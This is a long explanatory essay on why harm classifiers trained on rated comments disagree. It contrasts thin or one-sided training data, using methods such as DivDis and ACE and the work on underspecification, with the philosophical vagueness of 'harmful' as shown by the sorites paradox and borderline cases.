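# Vague harm and thin training data: two reasons learned concepts of harm disagree

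## Two reasons a learned harm classifier can be unsure

A harm classifier is a program that sorts text into harmful and not harmful. Social networks and news sites use classifiers to decide which comments to remove, and AI companies use them to screen people's requests to a chatbot and its answers. To build most of them, people label thousands or millions of comments as harmful or not, and a training procedure fits a model to those labels. The model's rule for harm is whatever the procedure found that reproduces the labels, and nobody writes it down.

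Many different rules can fit the same labels, so two models that sort the training comments equally well may give opposite answers on a new comment. Developers often treat this disagreement as a sign that the answer is uncertain. The models may disagree because the training comments were too few or too one-sided, in which case the right additional example would resolve the disagreement. They may also disagree because the word "harmful" is too vague to give a clear answer for that comment, or because people dispute the answer, and then it is much less clear what another example would do.

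### Learning "harmful" from rated comments

Civil Comments is a public collection of 1.8 million online comments. Several raters read each comment, and the collection records the share who called it toxic (Yadav, 2026, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*). "Toxic", the field's usual word for abusive or insulting text, is narrower than "harmful", but most of the evidence about how people label harm concerns toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes judging toxicity as inherently subjective, in contrast to identifying spam and phishing, where developers can rely on expert raters.

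To train a classifier, developers usually label each comment toxic or not by majority vote. A comment that six of ten raters called toxic then gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) object to datasets that keep only such aggregated labels, because these labels don't record the raters' disagreement.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest learners. It gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, adds up the weights of those in a comment, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the probabilities move towards the labels. "Idiot" ends up with a large positive weight and "thanks" with a negative one. Neural networks have far more weights and can take word order and context into account, but training also adjusts their weights to match the outputs to the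 labels.

The result is a harm hypothesis, which is one candidate rule for sorting cases into harmful and not harmful. It is usually a trained model, but a hand-made list of swearwords is also a harm hypothesis, though a crude one. Yadav compared a word list with a trained logistic regression on 142,658 Civil Comments, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where guessing scores 0.5. The word list scored 0.71 and the logistic regression 0.91. For years much research has measured toxicity with a single harm hypothesis, Google's Perspective API, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe as the de facto standard in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. The API goes out of service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

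### Three comments that split an ensemble

Three invented comments will serve as examples from here on.

Suppose that every harmful comment in the training set contains swearing and no harmless one does. Then the rules "harmful comments contain swearing" and "harmful comments threaten or abuse somebody" fit the training set equally well. But they disagree about a polite threat such as "I do hope you enjoy your walk home tonight. I know the route, and I shall be waiting," which any rater would call harmful. Text classifiers do learn shortcuts like the swearing rule. The method in *idSCD* (2026) relies on such shortcuts to try to identify which datasets a model was trained on, using associations between keywords and labels that hold within one dataset but have no causal bearing on the task.

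The mild insult is "You're not the sharpest mind in this thread, are you?" A rater who knows the platform, the language and the whole exchange still hesitates, because the remark is unkind but may not be unkind enough to count as harmful. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, discuss a similar real comment, which begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." They think one annotator could validly read it as harassment and another as sardonic but not rude.

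The satire is a mock headline about a religion: "Local god returns to earth; temple turns him away for lack of a donation receipt." Most members of the religion see an attack on what they hold sacred, while most other raters see a joke about greedy temples, and each rater is sure of their reading.

Suppose a platform runs an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task, and its developers treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. A common way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Models that fit the training examples should agree where those examples determine the answer, but they can disagree where the examples leave it open.

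Developers use ensembles because a single neural network tends to be overconfident. Yadav reports that when one commercial model, which had not been trained on Civil Comments, gave comments a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called them toxic. An ensemble can also be confidently wrong, since all its members may learn the same shortcut. For example, if ten models have all learned to identify harm by swearing, they will all pass a polite threat.

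But suppose the ten models split five to five on the threat because half of them have learned the swearing rule. They may also split five to five on the mild insult, because the training set contains many similar remarks with inconsistent labels and each model draws the line in a slightly different place. They may split the same way on the satire, because the labels of similar jokes depended on which group supplied most of the raters. The ensemble's output is the same in all three cases.

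The three cases seem to need different remedies. For the threat, a few labelled examples of polite threats would rule out the swearing rule. For the mild insult, another hundred raters would probably hesitate as the earlier ones did, so the platform might do better to draw a line by policy or treat the remark as borderline. For the satire, new raters from the same population would disagree in the same way, so somebody has to decide whose judgement governs the platform, or whether different communities on it get different rules.

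Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, wanted to use disagreement among five language-model agents to pick comments for human review. The agents were copies of one model with different instructions, such as to give weight to protection from harassment or to free expression. Wawer and Chudziak point out that the agents can disagree because of competing values, missing context or random variation, and that their verdicts alone do not show which.

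### Where ambiguity detection comes from

Ambiguity detection means flagging inputs on which hypotheses that fit the training data equally well give different answers. The idea took shape in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed it as an open problem in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. They asked how a system, given a training set and a model of the world, can find the dimensions that the training data neglect. They worried about a system that learns values from examples of happy people labeled "good" and suffering people labeled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these examples might be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system could then start building smiling dolls.

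The most common example in the literature is a story about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well, but the tank pictures had been taken in different weather from the others, and the network had learned to tell bright images from dim ones. The story seems to be folklore, since retellings disagree about whether the tanks were photographed on a sunny or a cloudy day. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) cites a better-documented case from medicine, a detector of collapsed lungs that had learned to detect chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so the program was finding patients who had already been diagnosed.

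Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from an online reference work on alignment, separates this problem from a more familiar one in computer science, in which a program asks a person about edge cases to place a boundary exactly. With the tank pictures, such a program might show its user random pixels at middling brightness. The baffled user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the program would end up with a more precise rule about brightness. The page calls instead for a program that detects that the user could have meant more than one idea. Similarly, a harm classifier that asked raters about milder and milder swearwords would refine its list of swearwords but never ask about the polite threat. It would also be asking about the words that raters begin to hesitate over.

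Choosing which rival ideas to ask about is itself hard. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that asks its programmers about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether brains matter only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious which of these questions is important, but nothing in the training data indicates it.

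*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem "inductive ambiguity identification" and considers existing methods that might help. One is the "Knows What It Knows" framework (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible given the labels so far. If the hypotheses all agree on a new case, the learner answers. If they disagree, it outputs a special symbol, a person supplies the correct label, and the learner discards the hypotheses that got the case wrong. Under the right conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. Taylor and colleagues stress that these conditions are demanding. A correct hypothesis has to be in the set from the start, and they knew of efficient algorithms only for simple families of hypotheses.

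The scheme also assumes that the person has a correct label to give. She does for the polite threat, and her answer permanently eliminates the swearing rule. For the mild insult, any label she gives will eliminate hypotheses that were no worse than the ones it keeps. For the satire, which hypotheses remain depends on which group she belongs to.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues, has worked on a broader version of the idea, called "concept extrapolation". Franklin and colleagues define it as the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal learned in a narrow context to a more general one. This is needed when features that occurred together in training no longer do. A classifier trained on images of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may have learned only to tell white from green, and would then misclassify a fox in the snow.

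Their other main example, death, is a different sort of case. Before the twentieth century a stopped heart could define death, because everything else about dying went along with it. Heart surgery broke that connection, and the general definition moved to brain death. Anyone who sees a fox in the snow already knows it is a fox, but once surgeons could stop a heart and restart it, people had to work out what "death" should now cover. Franklin and colleagues put both cases under one heading and describe the task in each as preserving as much of the concept's meaning as possible. Harm classifiers face both kinds of task, finding out what people already know, as with the fox, and something closer to making a decision, as with death.

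Researchers have since built methods that deliberately produce rival hypotheses from one training set, including those in Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate* and in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025). Lee et al. call a situation ambiguous when functions with near-perfect accuracy on the training data make different predictions on new inputs. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. They call a word ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does, and vague if it has borderline cases, with no clear line between where it applies and where it does not. All three comments can be ambiguous in the machine-learning sense, though none is unclear because of a word like "bank".

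### Measuring how raters divide

The evidence consists of the ensemble's answers and the raters' own labels. The simplest summary of the labels is the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each label for an item. If seven in ten raters call a comment harmful, its label distribution is 70% harmful and 30% not harmful.

Entropy condenses that distribution into one number, which is highest when the labels divide evenly. For two labels, with p the share of raters who said "harmful",

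H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and the unit is the bit. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47 bits, and a unanimous verdict 0 bits. Yadav uses this quantity as the measure of human disagreement over a comment.

Imagine that twenty raters label the three comments, ten from the religion that the satire mocks and ten from outside it.

| Comment | Ten models (harmful–not) | Raters inside the religion | Raters outside it | Entropy of all twenty labels |
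|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite threat | 5–5 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 0 bits |
| Mild insult | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–5 | 1 bit |
| Satire | 5–5 | 10–0 | 0–10 | 1 bit |

The entropy of the raters' labels separates the threat from the other two comments, but a new comment has no labels yet. Entropy does not separate the insult from the satire. To tell those apart, one has to know who the raters were or how sure each of them felt. Forced yes-or-no labels hide the raters' hesitation over the insult, because a hesitant answer is recorded the same way as a confident one.

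Entropy describes one comment at a time. For a whole collection, researchers use agreement statistics that correct for chance, since raters who label at random will still coincide now and then. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually showed and Dₑ the disagreement to expect if the same labels fell on the comments at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

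Alpha can be low even when raters agree on most comments. Suppose two raters label ten comments and disagree on two, so that Dₒ is 0.2. If they agree that four of the others are harmful and four are harmless, half of their twenty labels are "harmful". Dₑ, the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is then 0.53, and alpha is about 0.62. If they instead agree that all eight others are harmless, only two of the twenty labels are "harmful", Dₑ falls to 0.19, and alpha is about −0.06. The raters agree on 80% of the comments in both cases, but in the second they never both label the same comment harmful.

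Alphas for toxicity are low. Dutta and colleagues cite 0.5 for an earlier study of Wikipedia discussion pages and 0.38 for researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, and they calculated 0.136 for the original Civil Comments ratings. On the scale they use, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement and anything up to 0.20 as "slight". They also gave 50 comments to two small pools of people with experience in rating subjective material. The alphas were 0.27 and 0.40 for toxicity, and 0.59 and 0.81 for profanity. The sample was small, with only ten raters, but both pools agreed much more about profanity than about toxicity.

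## Underspecified training data

Suppose twenty raters all call a polite threat harmful, but only five of ten models trained on the same data label it harmful. The models disagree because their training data fits both the rule that swearing is harmful and the rule that abuse is harmful.

Learning theorists call the set of rules that fit a training set the version space. Let H be all the rules that a learner can represent, and let the training set consist of comments x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ. The version space is then

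V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n}.

A new label shrinks V only if some of its rules get the new comment wrong.

### One label against the swearing rule

The comments in the running example come in four types, and the training set contains only the first two.

| Type of comment | Label in the training set | Swearing rule | Abuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or abuse with swearing | harmful | harmful | harmful |
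| Friendly remark without swearing | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Polite threat | none | harmless | harmful |
| Friendly remark with swearing | none | harmful | harmless |

Another thousand comments of the first two types would leave both rules in the version space, but one polite threat labeled "harmful" would remove the swearing rule.

The labels so far fit both the abuse rule and the rule "harmful comments contain swearing or abuse somebody". Only a friendly remark with swearing, labelled "harmless", would rule out the second. Each unlabelled type of comment could be harmful or harmless, so two types allow 2 × 2 = 4 rules, and m types allow 2ᵐ. Real comments vary in far more than two ways, so no practical number of labels can exclude every alternative. A learner therefore has to favour some rules over others before it sees any labels, which researchers call its inductive bias. Neural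 networks tend to be biased towards simple rules, and checking for swearwords is simpler than judging threats.

### Models that tie on the usual test

Real labels contain mistakes, and a model that fits every label also learns the mistakes. Lee et al. therefore use a looser version space, the ε-optimal set, which contains every function whose average error on the distribution the training data came from is at most a small number ε. Other researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

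*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "pipeline" to mean the training data, the type of model and the training procedure together. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. Held-out data are the usual check on a classifier, but testing on them can't distinguish between these models. In the running example, they would be further examples of sweary insults and friendly remarks, and both rules would score 100%.

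D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a shortcut improves the score on the training source. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Every model trained on those pictures should have the same defect, and an ensemble of them would agree on the wrong answer. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound model scores as well as a flawed one, and arbitrary details such as the random starting weights determine which one training produces. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal only underspecification.

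One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only this rate. It is 10% a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 5 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20. But the first epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. Neither unknown is vague, and epidemiologists tell the two cases apart with another kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

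D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 did about equally well on the ordinary test, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

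*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) applies the idea to classifiers of online content. It defines arbitrariness as the share of items on which at least two competing models give conflicting predictions. If ten models with similar error rates classify 1,000 comments and at least one disagrees with the others on 120 of them, arbitrariness is 12%.

### How DivDis and ACE find rival rules

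Copies of one network may all learn the same shortcut, so Lee et al. (2022) deliberately train models to differ. Their method, DivDis ("Diversify and Disambiguate"), needs labelled examples and also unlabelled ones from the setting where the classifier will be used. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Labelling one photograph of a cow in a desert shows which of the two a classifier has learned.

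DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and each head gives its own answer. Training rewards three things at once:

- each head reproduces the labels of the labelled examples;
- on the unlabelled examples, the answers of any two heads are close to statistically independent, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's;
- each head calls roughly the expected share of examples positive, which stops a head from giving one answer to everything.

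Lee et al. ask for independence rather than outright opposition because a second head could use exactly the same features as the first and still give the opposite answer on every unlabelled example.

The second stage chooses between the heads. DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how far the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and the head with the most correct answers wins. Lee et al. also prove a bound for labels on randomly chosen examples. With N heads, and a gap Δ between the error rates of the best head and the next best,

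m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels suffice to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads, a gap of 0.4 and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, m is about 55. The gap matters most. Suppose two heads differ only in where they draw the line among mild insults, and raters split evenly on the remarks in between. Both heads are then wrong about equally often, Δ is close to zero, and the formula asks for an enormous number of labels. With a gap of 0.02 it asks for about 22,000.

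ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, also usually trains two heads, but it does not require them to be independent. Suppose a batch contains 100 unlabelled comments, and the developers assume that at least 5% of comments are harmless by rule A and harmful by rule B, and that at least 5% are the reverse. Training then goes as follows.

1. Both heads learn to reproduce the labelled comments.
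2. For each unlabelled comment, ACE multiplies head A's probability of "harmless" by head B's probability of "harmful". If A gives the polite threat a 0.7 chance of being harmless and B gives it a 0.6 chance of being harmful, the product is 0.42. A sweary insult that both heads call harmful with probability 0.95 gets 0.05.
3. ACE selects the five comments with the highest products and trains the heads as if A's correct label for them were "harmless" and B's were "harmful". The penalty for each is −log p_A(harmless) − log p_B(harmful), which falls to zero as both heads become certain.
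4. It does the same in the other direction with another five.
5. It puts no pressure to disagree on the remaining comments.

The heads disagree on only ten comments in a hundred, and they do so confidently because step 3 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. The assumed share of disagreements starts at zero and rises with each pass through the data, so the heads have little pressure to disagree at first. On datasets with uneven classes, Daniels and colleagues use a single quota for both directions of disagreement.

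A person still has to identify which head learned the intended rule. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated this step in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* by recreating the tank story with real photographs. Their first classifier learned to detect brightness, and their algorithm then produced a second classifier from the same photographs. A viewer could tell which one had learned to detect tanks by looking at the two photographs on which the classifiers differed most, but the demonstration did not include accuracy figures.

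### Benchmarks with a complete spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but fails in other cases that matter. It is complete if no training example breaks it, as with swearing in the running example. Researchers build image sets with complete spurious correlations to test their methods. Waterbirds-CC consists of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds, and its training set has waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. In another set, each image joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, and in training every car comes with a 0 and every truck with a 1. The unlabelled and test examples include the missing combinations.

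The usual score is accuracy on the worst group, for example landbirds on water. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee et al. report 7.0% for ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%, because the network had learned to classify by background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and DivDis reached 82.4%. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two methods that retrain on 128 such labels. On a text benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words in the training data were enough to predict the answer, DivDis raised the worst-group score from 22.8% to 71.5%.

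DivDis helped much less on data that had not been constructed to test it. For the collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains, Lee et al. found that DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient without a drain above a healthy one from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737.

All these methods assume something about how often the rival rules conflict in the unlabelled data, which Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. They prove that the correct pair of rules minimises DivDis's penalty at one mix rate only. If a share a of the unlabelled cases is positive by the first rule and a share b by the second, that rate is

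r = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The disagreement rate that DivDis assumes is 50% if both rules call half of the cases positive. If 10% of a platform's comments contain swearing and 10% abuse somebody, the assumed rate is 18%. DivDis then works as intended only if 18% of comments contain abuse without swearing or swearing without abuse, and 1% contain both. On most platforms swearing and abuse surely go together more often than that, so DivDis would push its heads to disagree about comments on which the correct rules agree. D-BAT, a similar method that Pagliardini and colleagues published in 2022, assumes that the two rules conflict on every unlabelled case. ACE needs only a lower bound on disagreement, and the correct pair of rules minimises its penalty whenever the assumed share of cases in each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true share.

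Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six benchmarks, five with pictures or points on a plane and one with text, and varied the true mix rate. ACE did best when its assumed share was slightly below the true one. The assumed share made a large difference on the original Waterbirds data, in which about 5% of training images break the pattern. ACE scored 70.9% on the worst group with an assumed share of 50%, but only 53.9% with an assumed share of 10%. Ordinary training scored 51.1% and DivDis 67.7%. The share can be estimated by raising it until the heads can no longer satisfy the training objective, but Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that two heads may learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature.

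An independent test of the two older methods, DivDis and D-BAT, supports the same conclusion. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix rate that suited them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower with the second-best type of network than with the best, and training more than two heads didn't meaningfully improve it. They also prove that a large set of rules can fit the training data and disagree widely with one another while none does better than guessing on new cases. So one of the heads will learn the intended rule only if the network's inductive bias already favours it to some degree. It also follows that when ACE's or DivDis's heads agree on a comment, this doesn't show that the training data determine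 the answer.

### Benchmark items without a clear answer

Most of these benchmarks are built so that every item has a right answer. The bird in a Waterbirds picture, for example, is a landbird or a waterbird whatever its background. But for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, a labelling company marked each photograph for 40 attributes, some of which are matters of taste or degree.

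In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 faces. The two labellers disagreed about "eyeglasses" on 3 faces and "male" on 23, but about "blond hair" on 101 and "attractive" on 377. The benchmark that Daniels and colleagues built from CelebA uses hair colour as the intended rule and gender as the shortcut, so perhaps a tenth of its faces have no agreed hair colour label. One of the four benchmarks that Lee et al. built from CelebA uses "attractive" as the correct label.

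| Intended label | Shortcut in training | Faces on which Wu's two annotators disagreed about the intended label | DivDis, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | lipstick | 17 of 1,000 | 90.8% |
| Heavy makeup | big lips | 181 of 1,000 | 84.8% |
| Wavy hair | high cheekbones | 299 of 1,000 | 80.6% |
| Attractive | smiling | 377 of 1,000 | 79.5% |

Across the four benchmarks, accuracy falls in the same order as the annotators' agreement. This is weak evidence, since there are only four and each has a different shortcut. Unclear labels don't explain all of the shortfall, because ordinary training reached 87.0% on wavy hair. In the last row, DivDis matched the company's verdicts on attractiveness in about 80% of cases, even though Wu's two annotators matched each other in only 62%. It had presumably learned something about the taste of whoever did the labelling, which the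 benchmark counts as accuracy.

High scores on these benchmarks therefore show that DivDis and ACE can recover an intended rule when there is one, but not how they handle borderline cases. If the training set contains no mild insults, ACE could well produce a strict rule and a lenient rule that both fit the data, and select a mild insult as a comment on which they disagree, just as it would select the polite threat.

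### More data and different data

Collecting more labels and checking whether the models still disagree may not show whether thin data or vagueness caused the disagreement. The usual vocabulary of uncertainty makes this test seem sound. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about a label that would remain for a perfect model given the same input, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance of how labels depend on inputs. Many researchers also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition contradicts the measure those researchers use.

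The proof uses a small example. Observations can come from two places, 0 and 1. A hidden coin toss, J, fixes the label at place 1, while each label at place 0 is a fresh coin toss independent of J. The learner trains only on data from place 0 and must predict the label at place 1. Its training labels give no information about J, so its uncertainty stays at one bit. None of that uncertainty is aleatoric, because J determines the answer. The standard measure, the information J would give about the answer, therefore counts all of it as epistemic, although more data from place 0 would not reduce it. A single observation from place 1 would remove it.

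Young accepts that most researchers, if asked, would say "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data or other. On that reading, reducibility depends on which data one is allowed to collect. But much practice assumes the stricter reading, that more data from the same source would reduce the uncertainty. Some systems, for instance, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more examples from that source.

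Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source.

Uncertainty about the polite threat can be either kind of epistemic uncertainty, depending on how the platform gathered its comments. If it found its harmful comments by searching for swearwords, the search will never return a polite threat, and the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible. If it sampled comments at random, a polite threat will turn up eventually. But if one comment in 10,000 is a polite threat, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000. Young proves a general version of this, in which the number of ordinary samples needed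 is inversely proportional to how often the informative kind appears. Someone who writes a polite threat by hand, or sends raters the comment the models disagree on, needs only one label.

More of the same data can slightly increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's simulations, it rose by a quarter as the number of ordinary observations went from 2 to 32.

Suppose the platform doubles its training set and its models still split five to five on the polite threat. The new comments came from the same search for swearwords as the old ones, so the split doesn't show that "harmful" is vague there. Young proposes a statistical test based on how epistemic uncertainty changes with the amount of data. A clear fall shows that ordinary data help, but a flat curve doesn't show that the concept is vague, because ordinary data may help too slowly to notice, or the informative examples may be somewhere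 the platform has never sampled.

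## Vague cases that no inquiry can settle

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because a man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again won't settle the question, since people who hesitate to call him tall already know his height.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and generality

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invents three number words to separate vagueness from two things that people often confuse with it.

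- "Nice₁" is vague. A number is nice₁ if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 open.
- "Nice₂" is ambiguous. It has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", so 15 is nice₂ in one sense and not in the other.
- "Nice₃" is general. It means "greater than 15", which covers infinitely many numbers, but every number either is nice₃ or isn't.

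"Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. Even if someone has settled on emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, because every sense is already part of the language, but she can't settle a borderline case that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example that nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A platform can tell its raters that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, and they will understand it as choosing among ordinary senses, but if it tells them that a remark is harmful when it contains two or more insults, it has made a new rule.

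### Relative and absolute borderline cases

The philosopher Roy Sorensen distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with a boy who may or may not be obese. People can't tell by looking at him. His mother calculates his body mass index, which counts him as obese above 30, but this test also has borderline cases. She could then consult a weight-for-height chart, but it ignores his ratio of fat to muscle and the size of his bones. At each stage the boy is a relative borderline case, meaning that the method in use can't settle whether he is obese but a better one could. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle it.

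Better methods can settle inquiries that had stalled. Murder inquiries, for example, sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that such twins have different fingerprints.

Charles Sanders Peirce described absolute borderline cases in a 1902 dictionary entry. He called a proposition vague when there are possible situations in which it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker would have taken it to hold. He meant that the uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is missing information. People who say "heap" have never fixed how many grains make one, so there is no number for an investigator to find.

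For the ensemble in the running example, the polite threat is a relative borderline case because one label settles it. The raters have no doubt about it. "See you on Friday" might be a relative borderline case for raters who read only that message, because they could probably tell whether it was a threat if they read the earlier ones.

The mild insult looks like an absolute borderline case. The rater already knows the platform, the language and the whole exchange. If she asked the target how he felt, he might say it stung a bit, but she would then have to decide whether stinging a bit is harm. The boy's mother has a similar problem, because each new test brings new borderline cases.

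A case can be borderline without lying in the middle of a scale. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives the example of moral responsibility. If it consists in several capacities, such as rationality and self-governance, someone with only some of them may be a borderline case of a responsible person. Similarly, a comment that its author meant cruelly but its target found funny could be a borderline case of "harmful".

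### Five symptoms of vagueness

Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that moral words have all the standard symptoms of vagueness. His main example is "honest", but the symptoms are easy to find in "harmful" too.

- **Imprecise gradability.** One remark can be much more harmful than another, but nobody can say that it is 2.3 times as harmful.
- **Boundarilessness.** No exact degree of nastiness separates harmful remarks from the rest.
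- **Borderlineness.** Some remarks are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.
- **Tolerance.** A tiny change, such as a slightly colder tone, doesn't turn a clearly harmless remark into a clearly harmful one.
- **Soriticality.** Enough tiny changes in a row lead to an absurd conclusion.

Constantinescu shows the last symptom with an argument about harm. Suppose that watching pornography isn't harmful to a man named Ben on the day he turns 40, and that one day can't make the difference. Then it wasn't harmful to him the day before, or the day before that. After about 12,000 such steps, we conclude that it wouldn't have been harmful to him when he was seven.

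The law draws a line at 18, but Constantinescu doubts that anyone seriously thinks this removes the vagueness of "harmful". If watching is harmful to Ben one second before midnight, when it is illegal, it is also harmful one second later, when it is legal. Similarly, a platform's cut-off for removing comments gives moderators a rule to follow without making "harmful" any more precise.

Sorensen gives a similar series for the word "wrong". Drawing 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a test, roughly all the blood in an adult's body, is definitely wrong. If so, drawing 4,999 millilitres is also wrong, and so on down to a single millilitre.

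### The sorites paradox

These arguments are versions of the sorites paradox, whose name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". Historians usually credit it to the fourth-century BC philosopher Eubulides. According to the paradox, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

To apply the paradox to the mild insult, imagine a row of 101 remarks numbered from 0 to 100. Remark 0 is "Thanks, that was helpful", remark 100 is a stream of vicious abuse, and each remark is very slightly nastier than the one before. The mild insult is remark 50. The argument is then:

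1. Remark 0 is not harmful.
2. If remark 0 is not harmful, then remark 1 is not harmful.
3. If remark 1 is not harmful, then remark 2 is not harmful.
4. The premises continue in this way up to "If remark 99 is not harmful, then remark 100 is not harmful."
5. Therefore remark 100 is not harmful.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", which is applied a hundred times. It also works in reverse, from the vicious abuse to the conclusion that the thank-you message is harmful.

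The obvious response, denying that the "if" premises are all true, means accepting in ordinary logic that some remark is harmless while the very next one is harmful. That is a sharp boundary, and "harmful" seemed vague because it appeared to have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the predicament as one in which competent speakers both must and must not draw a line.

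A real rater working along the row would have to switch from "harmless" to "harmful" somewhere. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that if the rater then went back along the row, the rater would keep using "harmful" for as long as she could, and so apply it to some items she had earlier called harmless. An experiment that Raffman ran with two psychologists confirmed this. A rater can therefore give the same borderline remark two different labels, depending on which remarks she has just read, without having learned anything new about it.

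### Epistemicism and the hidden line

Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary. They hold that there is a last harmless remark, perhaps number 46, so exactly one "if" premise is false. They take vagueness to be our ignorance of where that line is. Their view keeps classical logic, and its supporters also argue that someone who bets against each of the hundred steps crossing the line must lose one of those bets, because otherwise the row would never get from harmless to harmful.

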